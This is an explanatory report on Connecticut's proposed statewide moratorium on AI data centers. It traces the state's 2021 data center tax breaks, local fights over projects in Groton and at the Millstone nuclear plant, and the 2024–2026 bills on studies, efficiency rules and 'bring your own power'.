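# Connecticut's proposed statewide moratorium on AI data centers

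## The proposal in brief, and the background to it

In October 2026 Bob Duff, the Democratic majority leader of the Connecticut State Senate, said he would introduce a bill in the 2027 legislative session to pause AI data centers statewide. Duff represents Norwalk and Darien and has been majority leader since 2015, according to his official biography, *Bob Duff* (Connecticut Senate Democrats). Connecticut has no large AI data center, and Duff wants to keep it that way for now, Martinez (2026) reported in *Connecticut mulls over statewide moratorium on AI data centers*.

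Duff has left most of the details to the session. WLAD's local radio item *Connecticut Senator Proposes Statewide Pause on Data Centers* describes a pause on data centers in general while lawmakers study their effects on electricity, water, infrastructure costs and noise. Martinez mentions only AI data centers. The difference matters because Connecticut has had ordinary data centers for decades.

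### What a data center does

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of servers, which are computers that store and process data for the center's owner or for others. When someone checks a bank balance on a phone, the app requests it from a server somewhere else and displays the answer. Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* describes the larger sites as sprawling campuses of servers that store and transmit the data behind apps and websites.

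Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment, which often uses water. Operators also install backup generators, since an outage would cut off every customer at once. For neighbors, a data center is therefore more like a small industrial plant than an office, even though few people work inside.

In September 2026, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, distinguished small company server rooms from large AI data centers, according to WSHU's *Lamont says no to big data centers in CT* (2026). He did not object to a firm such as the insurer Cigna running computers "within their building for their own offices", but said the "fifteen hundred-acre" AI sites going up elsewhere would never come to Connecticut.

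Between those extremes are "edge" sites, which developers place near the people and machines that produce the data, for faster responses. Hartford Business Journal's *Grid Pressure* (2026) profiles one such developer, ReNew Developers of Colchester, whose sites typically need 4 to 10 megawatts. Its first Connecticut project is a 4-megawatt center in Bristol powered by on-site fuel cells. ReNew expects government and business users to rent rack space there for research, AI and other computing.

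An AI data center usually means a site built mainly to train or run AI models. Training a large model uses thousands of specialized chips at once, often for weeks, and those chips draw more power and give off more heat than the processors in an ordinary server. These sites therefore need much more electricity, and often much more water, than ordinary data centers, as Connecticut Public's *CT wants more data centers for AI, but challenges remain* (2025) noted.

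The label "AI data center" describes a building's use, however, and that use can change. Owners can refit old buildings and data centers with the power supply and cooling that AI chips need (Pennello, 2026, *New England's old buildings and old data centers could be upgraded*). In Trumbull, a decades-old data center could become one of the state's first for AI, even though the town passed a two-year moratorium in September (Pennello, 2026, *Trumbull could become home to one of CT’s first AI data centers*). A state law that stopped only new construction might not cover such a conversion. A law that applied only to "AI" centers would need a way to tell what the machines inside are used for.

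### Why megawatts

Power draw is easier to check, which is one reason lawmakers and engineers describe data centers in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts, a measure of how much power a site draws at a given moment. Utilities and grid operators track this because they need enough wires and power plants to meet peak demand. Customers pay mostly for energy, which is power multiplied by time. A site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household bills.

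Floor area is a poor way to define a large data center. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?*, University of Michigan professor Ben Green says the standard definition of a "hyperscale" data center is more than 10,000 square feet and more than 5,000 servers, but that developers now build far larger ones. Laws more often use a power threshold. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in early 2026 covers data centers capable of using 20 megawatts or more, according to DLA Piper's *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026).

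Green says that a project in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, is to use 1.4 gigawatts (1,400 megawatts), about as much as a million households. That works out to an average of 1,400 watts per household, or about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. At this rate, one megawatt matches the demand of roughly 714 households.

In 2024, The Day's *Legislature seeks data center study; Concerns raised over delays* described a plan for a hyperscale development in Connecticut that, at 300 megawatts, would be in the upper part of the size range for data centers.

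| Site or threshold | Power | Households with the same demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge site planned in Bristol | 4 MW | about 2,900 |
| Upper end of ReNew's usual range | 10 MW | about 7,100 |
| Threshold in the New York bill | 20 MW | about 14,300 |
| Hyperscale plan in Connecticut, 2024 | 300 MW | about 214,000 |
| One gigawatt | 1,000 MW | about 714,000 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1,400 MW | about 1,000,000 |

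These figures are rough because they assume that a data center always runs at its full rating, which overstates its use somewhat. But a household that heats with oil or gas may use well under 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, so the same data center would match more homes. Neither correction changes the main point, that data centers vary widely in power use. The Michigan project would draw as much power as 350 centers the size of the one in Bristol.

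The typical data center is nearer the Bristol end of the range. Hartford Business Journal cites a Congressional Research Service figure of about 25 gigawatts for all US data centers in 2024, and Harvard Gazette counts more than 4,000 in operation. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average of around 6 megawatts, though the two may not cover exactly the same sites or dates. The worry in Connecticut is about data centers many times larger than that, and about growth. The same Hartford Business Journal article reports a projection by the research firm 451 Research that national demand will reach 134 gigawatts by 2030, more than five times the 2024 figure.

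### A pause, a ban and a permanent rule

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building something, usually while officials write rules for it. The AI Now Institute, a policy group that favors such pauses, recommends in its guide *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* that they last at least 180 days, so that residents have time to learn about the issue and take part.

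A moratorium's wording determines what it stops. Hartford Business Journal's *New Haven weighs 12-month moratorium on data center development* describes a draft ordinance that would bar city departments for 12 months from accepting or approving applications for new data centers or conversions of existing buildings. A working group would have six months to recommend zoning standards, leaving the city six months to act on them. The New York bill would halt state and local permits for at least three years. According to DLA Piper, permits already issued would remain in force, but a half-built data center that still needed another permit would have to wait.

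In October 2026 the Zoning Commission of East Lyme, a town on the Connecticut coast, voted unanimously to ban all data center development indefinitely, as Moritz and Lockhart (2026) reported in *Across Connecticut, anxiety fuels data center backlash*. No developer had announced a plan there. The commission's chairwoman, Anne Thurlow, said it was good to ban data centers "until we know more about them" and that the town could always reverse the decision. A moratorium rests on the same reasoning. But when a moratorium runs out, building becomes possible again unless officials act, whereas East Lyme's ban will stay in place until officials lift it.

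A permanent rule allows some projects and sets conditions or limits on them. A pause can turn into a permanent rule, as it did in Groton. The town passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later prohibited those above 12,500 square feet. AI Now Institute counts this as a ban, which it is for hyperscale developers, though a small data center can still fit under the limit. Connecticut politicians discussed another permanent rule through much of 2026, known as "bring your own power," which requires a large electricity user to supply new generation to match its own demand.

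### Who decides what

In Connecticut, a town's zoning commission decides whether a data center can be built on a particular site, but no single office approves or rejects data centers as such. Lamont told WSHU that he would want state regulators to look at a large proposal first, but that the decision was ultimately the local community's.

The regulators he had in mind are at the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority, or PURA, which oversees the electric utilities and their rates. PURA does not license buildings, but it can shape the terms on which a utility serves a very large customer. Under a bill to write "bring your own power" into law, described in Hartford Business Journal's *Legislation would codify ‘bring your own power’ mandate for data centers*, utilities would file their service agreements for large customers with PURA.

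The Department of Energy and Environmental Protection (DEEP) handles energy policy and environmental permits, including those for air emissions from generators. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Requiring a Study Concerning Energy Efficiency Requirements* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the Senate in April 2025, would require DEEP's commissioner to examine efficiency requirements for AI data centers in consultation with PURA. The Connecticut Siting Council approves the location of power plants, transmission lines and similar facilities. A data center that builds its own power plant or needs a new high-voltage line may therefore need the council's approval for that plant or line, though the council does not rule on the server building.

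ISO New England runs the electric grid and wholesale power markets for the six New England states. It must keep enough supply to meet customers' total demand, but it cannot deny a building a zoning permit.

This division of powers complicates a statewide pause, because a bill would have to specify which approvals stop. The New York bill does this by naming state and local permits of any kind. A Connecticut statute also could not stop a data center in Massachusetts or New Hampshire, even though that data center would draw on the same regional power supply. Duff's September opinion piece, *No new data centers in New England until we write the rules* (Duff, 2026), had called for a broader pause, with no new data centers anywhere on the New England grid until strict laws were in place.

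### What Connecticut has now

Connecticut Public found in February 2025 that published estimates of the number of data centers in Connecticut ranged from 17 to 59. Lamont's office said it did not keep count. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. Some lists may include only buildings that rent space to outside customers, while others add data centers that companies run for themselves. Lists may also differ on whether a campus of three buildings counts as one site or three.

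WSHU describes the existing sites as smaller data centers spread around the state. Cigna runs one in Windsor for its own business, and the older building in Trumbull is now a candidate for AI use. Moritz and Lockhart reported that even in October 2026, efforts to pause or ban data centers had outpaced proposals to build them.

The price of electricity is the main reason the largest builders have gone elsewhere. Electricity is the biggest operating cost of a data center, ReNew's chief executive, John Matheson, told Hartford Business Journal. The newspaper put Connecticut's average commercial rate at 21 to 23 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 13.19 cents nationally. A 100-megawatt site running all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $193 million at 22 cents and about $116 million at the national average, a difference of some $77 million. Very large customers usually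 pay less than the average commercial rate, so the real gap is probably smaller, but a developer who can choose between Connecticut and Virginia or Texas would still notice it. Massachusetts is also an unlikely place for hyperscale projects, according to *Bracing for the data center boom* (Klein, 2026), because businesses there pay 24 cents and land is among the most expensive in the country.

High electricity prices have not deterred every developer. Generating power on site avoids part of that cost and, Matheson says, a wait of years for a grid connection. By early December 2026, a developer had proposed building what would be the state's largest data center in Cromwell. Hundreds of residents protested, and the town enacted a six-month moratorium, as Moritz (2026) reported in *Cromwell enacts six month moratorium on data centers*.

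## Tax breaks and the first disputes, 2021 to 2024

Five years before he called for a pause, Duff helped pass a law to bring data centers to Connecticut. LegiScan's *CT HB06514* (2021) lists him among the sponsors of House Bill 6514, which offered data center owners exemptions from sales and property taxes for up to 30 years. Developers soon approached several towns in eastern Connecticut, and their two best-known plans, in Groton and Waterford, faced local opposition. By 2024, some of the legislators who had voted for the tax breaks wanted to know how large data centers would affect the electric grid.

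### How the incentives work

A data center that qualifies pays no state sales tax on its equipment, its electricity, or the services it buys to build and run the site. It also pays no local property tax on its land, buildings, servers, or backup generators. The largest investors are also exempt for 30 years from any tax Connecticut might impose on trades of stocks and bonds. Connecticut had no such tax in 2021.

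Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Incentives for Qualified Data Centers* (2021), a data center's owner, operator or long-term tenant applies for a tax exemption to the commissioner of the Department of Economic and Community Development (DECD), the agency that recruits businesses to the state. An approved applicant signs an agreement with the commissioner and then has five years to reach a minimum investment, which depends on the location and the length of the exemption.

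| Location | Investment for 20 years | Investment for 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise zone or federal opportunity zone | $50 million | $200 million |
| Anywhere else in the state | $200 million | $400 million |

In 2021 Connecticut had enterprise zones in 18 towns and federal opportunity zones in 27. Both offer tax benefits to investors, and the opportunity zones are specifically for distressed communities. Land, construction, equipment and operating costs count toward the minimum investment, so a fairly small building full of expensive hardware can qualify. The act sets no minimum number of jobs and no limit on electricity or water use.

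In return for the tax break, the owner must negotiate a "host municipality fee agreement" with the town before construction starts. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research wrote in its *OLR Bill Analysis HB 6514* (2021) that it was unclear what the fee was for or what the agreement had to contain. In practice the fee replaces property tax, and CT Mirror reported that a town could set it below, at or above the amount of tax it was giving up. An owner who breaks the agreement has 180 days to fix the breach before property tax is due again. DECD can likewise end its own agreement with the owner and recover unpaid taxes with penalties.

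Suppose an owner buys $100 million of servers. At Connecticut's sales tax rate of 6.35%, the exemption saves $6.35 million. If the owner replaced the servers every five years at the same cost, a 20-year agreement would cover four purchases and save $25.4 million. A 100-megawatt site with an annual power bill of $193 million, as in the earlier calculation, would save about another $12 million a year if the same rate applied to the whole bill.

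The state loses that money only if the data center would have come anyway. David Lehman, then DECD's commissioner, said in Connecticut Public's *Will Connecticut’s Race To Attract Data Centers Pay Off?* that many other states already exempted data center equipment and that Connecticut would see no such investment for ten years unless it did the same. The legislature's Office of Fiscal Analysis expected no effect on revenue, which fits his reasoning. His claim is hard to test, though, because nobody can observe which projects would have come without the tax breaks.

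### A quick vote and a promise

The proposal had one public hearing, on February 23, 2021, and the House passed the bill the next day by 133 to 13. Legislative leaders used emergency certification, a procedure that sends a bill straight to the floor.

Connecticut hurried because New Jersey lawmakers were considering a tax of a quarter of a cent on every electronic financial transaction. Much of Wall Street's computing is in New Jersey, and Lamont's administration was talking to the exchanges about moving it to Connecticut. The exchanges wanted assurance that Connecticut would not impose a similar tax. Had the New Jersey tax passed, Lehman estimated, data center companies might have invested up to $750 billion in Connecticut. But the New Jersey bill stalled, and within months Lehman said the exchanges had no imminent plans to move. By then, Connecticut had already committed to incentives for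 all kinds of data centers.

Lamont was enthusiastic about data centers in 2021, though by 2026 he was ruling out the largest AI sites. "Connecticut needs to get in the game and bring this industry to our state," he said in the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Applauds House Approval of Legislation Promoting Development of Data Centers* (2021). Heather Somers, a Republican senator from Groton, argued that developers would probably not come without 30-year agreements. The building trades also wanted the work, and their council put unemployment among members at 30%, according to The Day's *Senate passes bill giving tax breaks to eligible data centers*.

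Opponents came from both parties. Rob Sampson, a Republican, called the bill corporate welfare. Matt Lesser, a Democrat, objected to tax competition between neighboring states. Alex Kasser, also a Democrat, said 30 years was a long time to exempt an industry from taxes in exchange for "a skeletal staff."

Concerns about air pollution held up the bill. Some data centers run their diesel backup generators at peak hours, even without an outage, to draw less power from the grid. Senate Democrats put off a vote planned for February 25 and negotiated with Lamont's office over the following days. On March 1, Duff, Senate President Martin Looney and Christine Cohen, who co-chaired the Environment Committee, announced an agreement for the Senate to pass the tax breaks that day and vote later in the session on a second bill covering diesel emissions, green building standards and environmental justice.

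Duff spoke as a supporter in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Leaders Announce Plans for Environmental Protections Regarding Data Centers* (2021). He said Connecticut was "well positioned to attract new industries like data centers" and cited its fast connections, trained workforce and available real estate. He also spoke of a duty to limit the environmental damage, and saw no need to choose between a modern economy and clean air. None of the three senators mentioned how data centers might affect household electricity bills. The Senate passed the tax breaks by 29 to 5, and Lamont signed them on March 4.

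The promised standards were drafted but went no further. Section 4 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Environmental Air Quality* (2021), House Bill 6551, would have applied to data centers that signed a tax agreement with DECD. Their emergency generators would have had to meet at least the federal "Tier 2" emissions standard. Generators that ran outside emergencies would have faced a tighter limit of 0.72 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Each data center would also have needed a green building certificate within 180 days of opening.

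The Environment Committee approved the bill, but it never passed either chamber. Its last recorded action came on April 20, 2021, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Environmental Air Quality* (2021). The standards came up again in a June special session, as an amendment to a budget bill. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2021) describes the amendment as setting generator emission limits and green building standards for data centers with tax agreements. The House rejected it 52 to 88, according to LegiScan's *CT SB01202* (2021). Some members may have voted no to protect a negotiated budget, not because they objected to the standards. The tax breaks took effect on July 1 without the standards.

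The next year, DEEP itself proposed restricting emissions from large diesel generators. CT Examiner's *Data Centers Cry Foul as DEEP Takes Aim at Diesel Generator Emissions* (2022) reported that people trying to bring data centers to the state warned the proposal could end the industry's interest. Duff and his colleagues had hoped to have both the industry and the standards, but industry advocates now said the state might have to choose between them.

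### Groton says no

Thomas Quinn was the most active developer in these years, first leading Gotspace Data Partners and later NE Edge. He had worked closely on the 2021 law. A paid article in a trade publication credited Gotspace with creating the incentives and lobbying the bill through, but an advertisement is weak evidence for that.

Quinn looked for towns that own their electric utilities, because a developer might negotiate a lower price there. The price of electricity was the state's main disadvantage. Connecticut Public reported in 2021 that industrial customers paid 12 to 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 5.5 cents in Northern Virginia. Before the tax breaks took effect, Gotspace had signed fee agreements with Griswold, Groton, Bozrah and Wallingford.

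A fee agreement sets what a developer will pay but does not give permission to build. In Groton, NE Edge proposed two buildings of 250,000 square feet each near Interstate 95. The town's Planning and Zoning Commission responded with its one-year moratorium in June 2022 and the permanent limit of 12,500 square feet in June 2023, according to The Commercial Record. Each of NE Edge's buildings would have been 20 times that size.

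A local commission could still stop a project for which the state had waived taxes, and the law's supporters had presented this local power as a safeguard. Randy Collins of the Connecticut Conference of Municipalities, which represents towns, repeatedly told legislators in 2021 that a town could turn down an agreement it didn't like.

NE Edge offered Bozrah, a town of fewer than 2,500 residents, $3.5 million a year for a data center of nearly a million square feet. The payment would equal more than a third of the town's $10 million budget. A small town with little other business has more reason to accept such an offer than a crowded shoreline town like Groton. Bozrah's first selectman, Glenn Pianka, dismissed residents' worries about noise, traffic and wildlife as typical complaints about any development, and said consultants had found that modern noise controls could deal with the sound.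 NE Edge had not filed a land-use application there when The Commercial Record described the offer.

### The plan for Millstone

NE Edge's largest plan was in Waterford, on the grounds of the Millstone nuclear power station. In February 2022 the company signed a memorandum of understanding with the plant's owner, Dominion Energy. NE Edge wanted to lease about 55 acres for two two-story data centers totaling about 1.5 million square feet, and a switchyard to draw power directly from the reactors.

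Millstone's site vice president, Michael O'Connor, said the data center would use 200 to 300 of the roughly 2,100 megawatts the plant produces, or about 10 to 14 percent. In March 2023, NE Edge agreed to pay Waterford $231 million over 30 years, an average of $7.7 million a year, in return for the property tax exemption. Waterford lies outside both kinds of tax zone, so NE Edge would have needed to invest $400 million to get the full 30-year exemption.

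The arrangement was "behind the meter," meaning the electricity would go from the plant to the data center without entering the public grid. This would cut the data center's power costs considerably. NE Edge also told the town that it would come "at no cost to ratepayers," according to the Connecticut Siting Council's *Petition No. 1586* (2024).

That may be true of the wiring, but it doesn't account for the power supply. If the data center took 300 megawatts, Millstone would send about 1,800 megawatts to the grid instead of 2,100, and other plants would have to make up the difference. If the reactors shut down, the data center would draw backup power from the grid, and other plants would have to supply 300 megawatts more than they would in a shutdown today. How much this would add to bills depends on what the replacement power costs.

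Connecticut's ratepayers also had a stake in Millstone. In 2018 ISO New England concluded that closing the plant would lead to rolling blackouts during a winter peak. To keep it open, Connecticut contracted through 2029 for enough of its output to cover about 36% of the state's load. Customers of the utilities Eversource and United Illuminating bear the entire cost. Supporters of the data center cited the plant's uncertain future. O'Connor told Waterford's representative town meeting in December 2023 that another steady customer would help the plant run for longer, as CT Mirror (2024) reported. This argument has some merit because the state contract ends in 2029, but the data center would buy at most a seventh of the output, so Dominion would still need buyers for the rest.

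Residents began organizing in 2023. Their chief concern was noise, and they also complained that the town had told them little, according to The Day's *Waterford residents criticize lack of information about data center*. Bryan Sayles, who organized the first meetings, also argued that the project would cancel out the 304 megawatts Connecticut expected from the offshore wind farm Revolution Wind. A 300-megawatt data center would use more energy over a year than 304 megawatts of wind turbines produce, because it runs day and night while the turbines reach their rated output only when the wind is strong enough.

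The project also had local backers. The building trades council predicted a million hours of union work. Tony Sheridan, a former first selectman who ran the regional chamber of commerce, thought NE Edge had been open enough about its plans.

A decision about the boundary of the Millstone site stopped the project. The whole site is an electric generating site under the Siting Council's authority. In July 2023 Dominion asked the council to rule that it could redraw the boundary without a new certificate. This would have put the data center outside the site and left Waterford's own commissions to review the buildings. The council's staff found that neither Dominion nor NE Edge had submitted any site plan to the town, and that nobody had looked at other sites in Waterford.

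On January 4, 2024, the council voted 4 to 2 to decline the request "without prejudice," which left Dominion free to apply again. Its formal reason was that it had too little information about the data centers and their direct connection to the reactors to judge the effects on the environment and ratepayers. Two members gave broader reasons, according to The Day's *Siting council deals initial blow to Waterford data center project*. Robert Silvestri hoped to see more nuclear generation on the site, perhaps from small reactors, and John Morissette was uncomfortable giving up land that the state had approved for power plants.

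The representatives of DEEP's commissioner and PURA's chair cast the two votes against the motion, according to the Connecticut Siting Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). Both men also opposed taking up the petition that day, so they may have voted no because they wanted more time, not because they supported the data center.

Drainville (2025) reported that Quinn kept promoting the project and that Waterford's selectmen voted 2 to 1 in April 2025 to let NE Edge transfer the fee agreement to a subsidiary. In 2026, however, Hartford Business Journal's *CT considers bring your own power model for data center development* said the council's decision had effectively halted the plan.

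### The study bill of 2024

Two months after the Siting Council's vote, legislators held a hearing on Senate Bill 299. The original text, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Data Centers* (2024), was a single sentence requiring PURA to open a proceeding by July 1, 2024, on how large data centers affect the reliability of the electric distribution system. Norm Needleman, the Democratic senator who co-chaired the Energy and Technology Committee, said he had the NE Edge project in mind.

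Lamont's departments disagreed about the bill. DEEP's commissioner, Katie Dykes, supported it, telling the committee that the state needed rules to keep data centers from shifting costs to other ratepayers. Dan O'Keefe, who had succeeded Lehman at DECD, instead wanted the state to study how to support data centers, and warned of "a limited window of opportunity." The Day reported that Quinn also opposed the study, saying the delay could cause Connecticut to lose the project to another state. The building trades council, which had a labor agreement with NE Edge, sided with him. Environmental groups backed the bill, and the Connecticut League of Conservation Voters asked legislators to add climate effects to the study.

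The committee approved the bill by 15 to 4. On the Senate floor, Needleman replaced the text with a version that covered only data centers connected directly to power plants of 50 megawatts or more, but widened the study to include the state's climate goals and whether energy would remain affordable. O'Keefe had wanted to redirect the study, but his department, DECD, was to conduct it jointly with DEEP and report by January 1, 2025. The Senate passed this version on May 3 by 30 to 6. The bill died on the calendar without a House vote, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00299* (2024).

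Holly Cheeseman, a Republican from East Lyme, offered the PURA version of the study bill as an amendment, and House Democrats rejected it on a party-line vote, according to Connecticut House Republicans' *Cheeseman amendment to study data centers voted down by House*. The same release wrongly describes Senate Bill 299 as a pause on data centers; neither version of the bill would have stopped anyone from building. Cheeseman and a citizens' group from Waterford and East Lyme did, however, call separately for a pause on any data center in the state until a study was complete, more than two years before Duff called for one.

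Cheeseman had supported the tax breaks in 2021, but she said in The Day's *Legislative committee approves data center study bill* that she now worried about the plan near her district and about "adding yet another huge source of demand in our grid." Needleman, who had called the 2021 measure "the bill for our future" and steered it through the legislature, said lawmakers had not fully considered the impact of data centers when they passed it.

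The size of the projects probably explains much of this. In 2021, Gotspace and other developers were aiming for data centers of about 32 megawatts, according to Connecticut Public. The Millstone plan was more than nine times as large, and NE Edge was promoting it as a site for AI. Needleman still didn't object to data centers in general, but he worried about one very large customer inside a nuclear plant using the public grid as its backup.

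Paul Ackert, a Republican representative from Coventry, voted against the study because he thought it contradicted the earlier law. He said the state had offered companies a tax break to come to Connecticut and was now telling them to wait and perhaps invest elsewhere. Legislators left the tax breaks in place in the 2024 session and did not take up a bill to eliminate them until 2026.

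## From recruiting data centers to demanding their own power, 2025 to mid-2026

In February 2025, a year after the Siting Council stopped the Millstone plan, Governor Lamont was still promoting it. He said at a breakfast at Fairfield University that Millstone was "ready to have a major data center there" and that the whole region would benefit. Waterford residents had campaigned against the plan, but Lamont brushed aside a question about local opposition, Connecticut Public reported. "There's no NIMBY [not in my backyard] when it comes to data centers," he said.

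Lamont also wanted an AI center in the Stamford area, and his office was encouraging data centers across the state. He knew they would need a lot of electricity, and in 2025 his solution was to expand nuclear power and ask Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, for help getting cheaper energy into Connecticut. A year later, he wanted developers, rather than government, to supply the power.

### The efficiency bill of 2025

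The day before Lamont spoke in Fairfield, the legislature's Energy and Technology Committee held a hearing on Senate Bill 1292, a bill to regulate AI data centers. The original version, *An Act Concerning Energy and Water Efficiency Requirements* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), covered any AI data center with a load of at least one megawatt, a quarter of the size of the edge site in Bristol. Owners would have had to report their electricity and water use, water sources and backup generators to DEEP every quarter. DEEP would have published energy and water data on a website and written binding efficiency standards.

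The reports would have included two standard measures of efficiency. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 30 units for cooling and other overhead for every 100 it uses for computing has a score of 1.3. Water usage effectiveness is the site's water intake divided by the same computing energy.

Most witnesses supported the bill, and several wanted it to go further, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025). Claire Coleman, the state's consumer counsel, who represents utility customers, said the data would help regulators keep other customers from subsidizing data centers. Save the Sound, an environmental group, wanted the rules to cover all data centers, which would have avoided having to decide which ones count as AI. The Sierra Club's Connecticut chapter asked legislators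 to make data centers obtain new renewable power to meet their own demand, a year before Lamont took up a similar idea. One resident, Kevin Gough, preferred a complete ban on AI data centers and supported the bill only as the best the state could do.

Lori Brown of the Connecticut League of Conservation Voters asked whether an AI data center's needs would come before everyone else's in a drought. In *Testimony on SB 1292*, Brown (2025) also complained that the 2021 tax breaks had never had a public hearing. They did have one, but only a day before the House vote.

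David Jarvis of the regional carpenters' council was the only opponent who gave a name. He said AI projects would give apprentices a start in the trades and that neighboring states were already trying to attract these projects.

On March 18, 2025, the committee voted 24 to 0 for a substitute that replaced the reports and standards with a study. DEEP was to consider energy efficiency practices, renewable power, and whether data centers could cut their demand when the grid was under strain. The substitute no longer mentioned water. The committee's report describes it as limiting the use of diesel backup generators, but the substitute's text only requires DEEP to consider such limits.

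Even the study bill failed. It reached the Senate calendar on April 7, 2025, and the Connecticut General Assembly's official history shows no further action. DEEP's report would have been due on February 1, 2026, three days before Lamont announced his new position on data centers to the legislature.

### Lamont's condition

In his State of the State address on February 4, 2026, Lamont said Connecticut would "slow down new data centers, unless they add more generation as well." He contrasted Connecticut with cheaper states that had welcomed huge data centers and whose energy supplies then came under strain. He had no accompanying bill, and his communications director, Rob Blanchard, told Hartford Business Journal that the concept was "very premature" and that no law or regulation on the subject existed.

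Later that month, Lamont told CT Mirror that the state would not accept major new data centers "if they suck energy, drive up prices." He said that electricity prices had become the dominant issue and that data centers would not help.

Developers' interest in New England had also grown. Jacob Lucas, who runs transmission planning at Eversource, told the same outlet that few large developers had wanted to connect to the region's grid as recently as 2024. By early 2026, planners were studying between 2,000 and 7,000 megawatts of capacity for possible use by data centers, enough for 20 to 70 sites of 100 megawatts each. The wide range suggests that many of these inquiries were speculative, and a developer can request a study without building anything. Still, the top of the range is more than 20 times the size of the Millstone plan.

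Lamont's condition was much weaker than a moratorium, since a developer who brought enough generation could go ahead. Lee Hoffman, a Connecticut energy lawyer, welcomed it for that reason. He thought the state did not want a moratorium and that the governor was asking it to be "smart about this." John Matheson of ReNew said his company was completely aligned with the governor. ReNew's small sites run on their own fuel cells, so the condition would have cost the company nothing.

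### How "bring your own power" would have worked

House Bill 5469, which the Energy and Technology Committee introduced on March 5, turned Lamont's remark into a set of rules. It covered any electricity customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, whether a data center or a factory. It was meant to keep very large new customers from using up power existing customers relied on. If demand rises by 100 megawatts and supply does not, the grid has to run more expensive plants, and everyone pays more. The effect on prices should be much smaller if the new customer also adds 100 megawatts of supply.

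The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis HB 5469* (2026) describes two ways to comply. A customer could buy power from a "co-located" plant, which supplies it directly, either behind a grid connection or without one. Alternatively, it could take power from the grid and contract for new generation elsewhere.

Both routes required enough new generation to cover a data center's entire expected load, plus a reserve margin that PURA would set. The bill gave no figure for the margin. If PURA set it at 15%, for example, a data center with an expected load of 100 megawatts would need 115 megawatts of new generation.

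| | Power plant connected directly to the data center | Power from the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New generation needed | 115 MW | 115 MW |
| Who answers to PURA | The plant's owner, who needs a license and files yearly reports | The utility, which files a tariff (its rates and terms) for large customers |
| Plants that count | Those entering service from July 1, 2026, or added capacity at an older plant | Those entering service from July 1, 2026, that have never cleared a regional capacity auction |
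| When PURA could waive the requirement | If this is best for all ratepayers and fits the state's energy plans | If the data center can cut its demand enough to make new generation unnecessary |

On the first route, the developer might build a gas plant or a large bank of fuel cells next to the data center. Its capacity would have to be nearly 29 times the Bristol data center's load, and the Siting Council would keep its authority over the location. Power from Millstone's existing reactors would not count, because they entered service decades too early. NE Edge could have gone ahead there only if Millstone had added enough capacity to cover the data center or if PURA had granted a waiver.

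On the second route, the data center would connect to Eversource's lines and sign a contract with, for example, a new power plant in another town. The rule about auctions is meant to ensure that this contract adds to the region's power supply. ISO New England holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available when the region needs them. Other customers already count on the plants that have cleared an auction, so a data center that bought power from one of them would not add to the supply.

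The grid route would also have required the utility to ensure that a new customer could pay for at least 85% of the service it requested for at least ten years. A data center that requested 100 megawatts and used only 40 would still owe for 85. The customer would also have had to post a deposit large enough to protect other customers from a material rate increase if it closed early, and show that its project did not duplicate another one in Connecticut or elsewhere. Developers sometimes ask several utilities to serve the same project, and a utility that planned for every request would build far too much.

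The rules still had weaknesses. A 49-megawatt data center would have been exempt, and a developer might have tried to avoid the rules by splitting a 100-megawatt campus among several customers. It is also unclear from the official analysis whether the new generation had to match the data center's use hour by hour. That matters a great deal for solar power. CT Mirror put the output of a 700-acre solar array at roughly 100 megawatts, but the array would produce nothing at night, when the data center would still be running. PURA would probably have had to settle the question in the proceeding that the bill required it to open by January 1, 2027.

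Lamont's office backed the bill before its hearing on March 12. Blanchard told Hartford Business Journal that large new users "should bring new power generation with them" so that the economy could grow without raising costs for residents and small businesses. Fred Carstensen, a University of Connecticut economist who has long promoted data centers, had acknowledged to CT Mirror in February that under the existing rules, ratepayers would bear a significant share of the cost of new infrastructure and power plants while the AI industry took all of the benefit.

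Ayse Coskun, an engineer at Boston University, said in WSHU's *CT continues debate over AI data center regulations* (2026) that some big companies might bring their own power but that this was "not a scalable solution." A private plant serves a single customer and can fall outside the public oversight that applies to the grid. The bill addressed the oversight part of her objection by requiring a PURA license, but 115 megawatts of private generation would still be of little use to neighbors during a shortage. Coskun preferred that data centers work with local officials and adapt their power use to the state of the grid, which the bill's waiver for flexible customers would have encouraged.

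The committee approved the bill 26 to 0 on March 19. It went onto the House calendar on April 7 and stayed there. BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Colocated Electric Suppliers And Large Electric Load Customers* (2026) lists it as dead on May 6, the last day of the session.

### The attempt to end the tax breaks

The same committee also tried to end the incentives that legislators had passed in 2021. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Eliminating Certain Tax Incentives for Data Centers* (2026), Senate Bill 245, would have barred DECD from accepting new applications starting July 1, 2026. Companies already in the program would have kept their exemptions under existing agreements.

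Cigna, which was planning a $386 million renovation of its data center in Windsor, was the only company that had qualified for the tax breaks in five years. Because the data center already existed, the renovation is weak evidence that the tax breaks had drawn anyone to Connecticut.

At the hearing on February 24, environmental groups, AARP and dozens of individuals supported the bill, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). Save the Sound called it the minimum the state should consider and noted that moratoriums had been proposed in six states. Coleman neither endorsed nor opposed it in her written recommendations. She wanted data centers to form their own class of electricity customer, with financial guarantees and exit fees so that ratepayers would not pay for equipment built for a project that failed. House Bill 5469, which appeared nine days later,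 contained similar protections.

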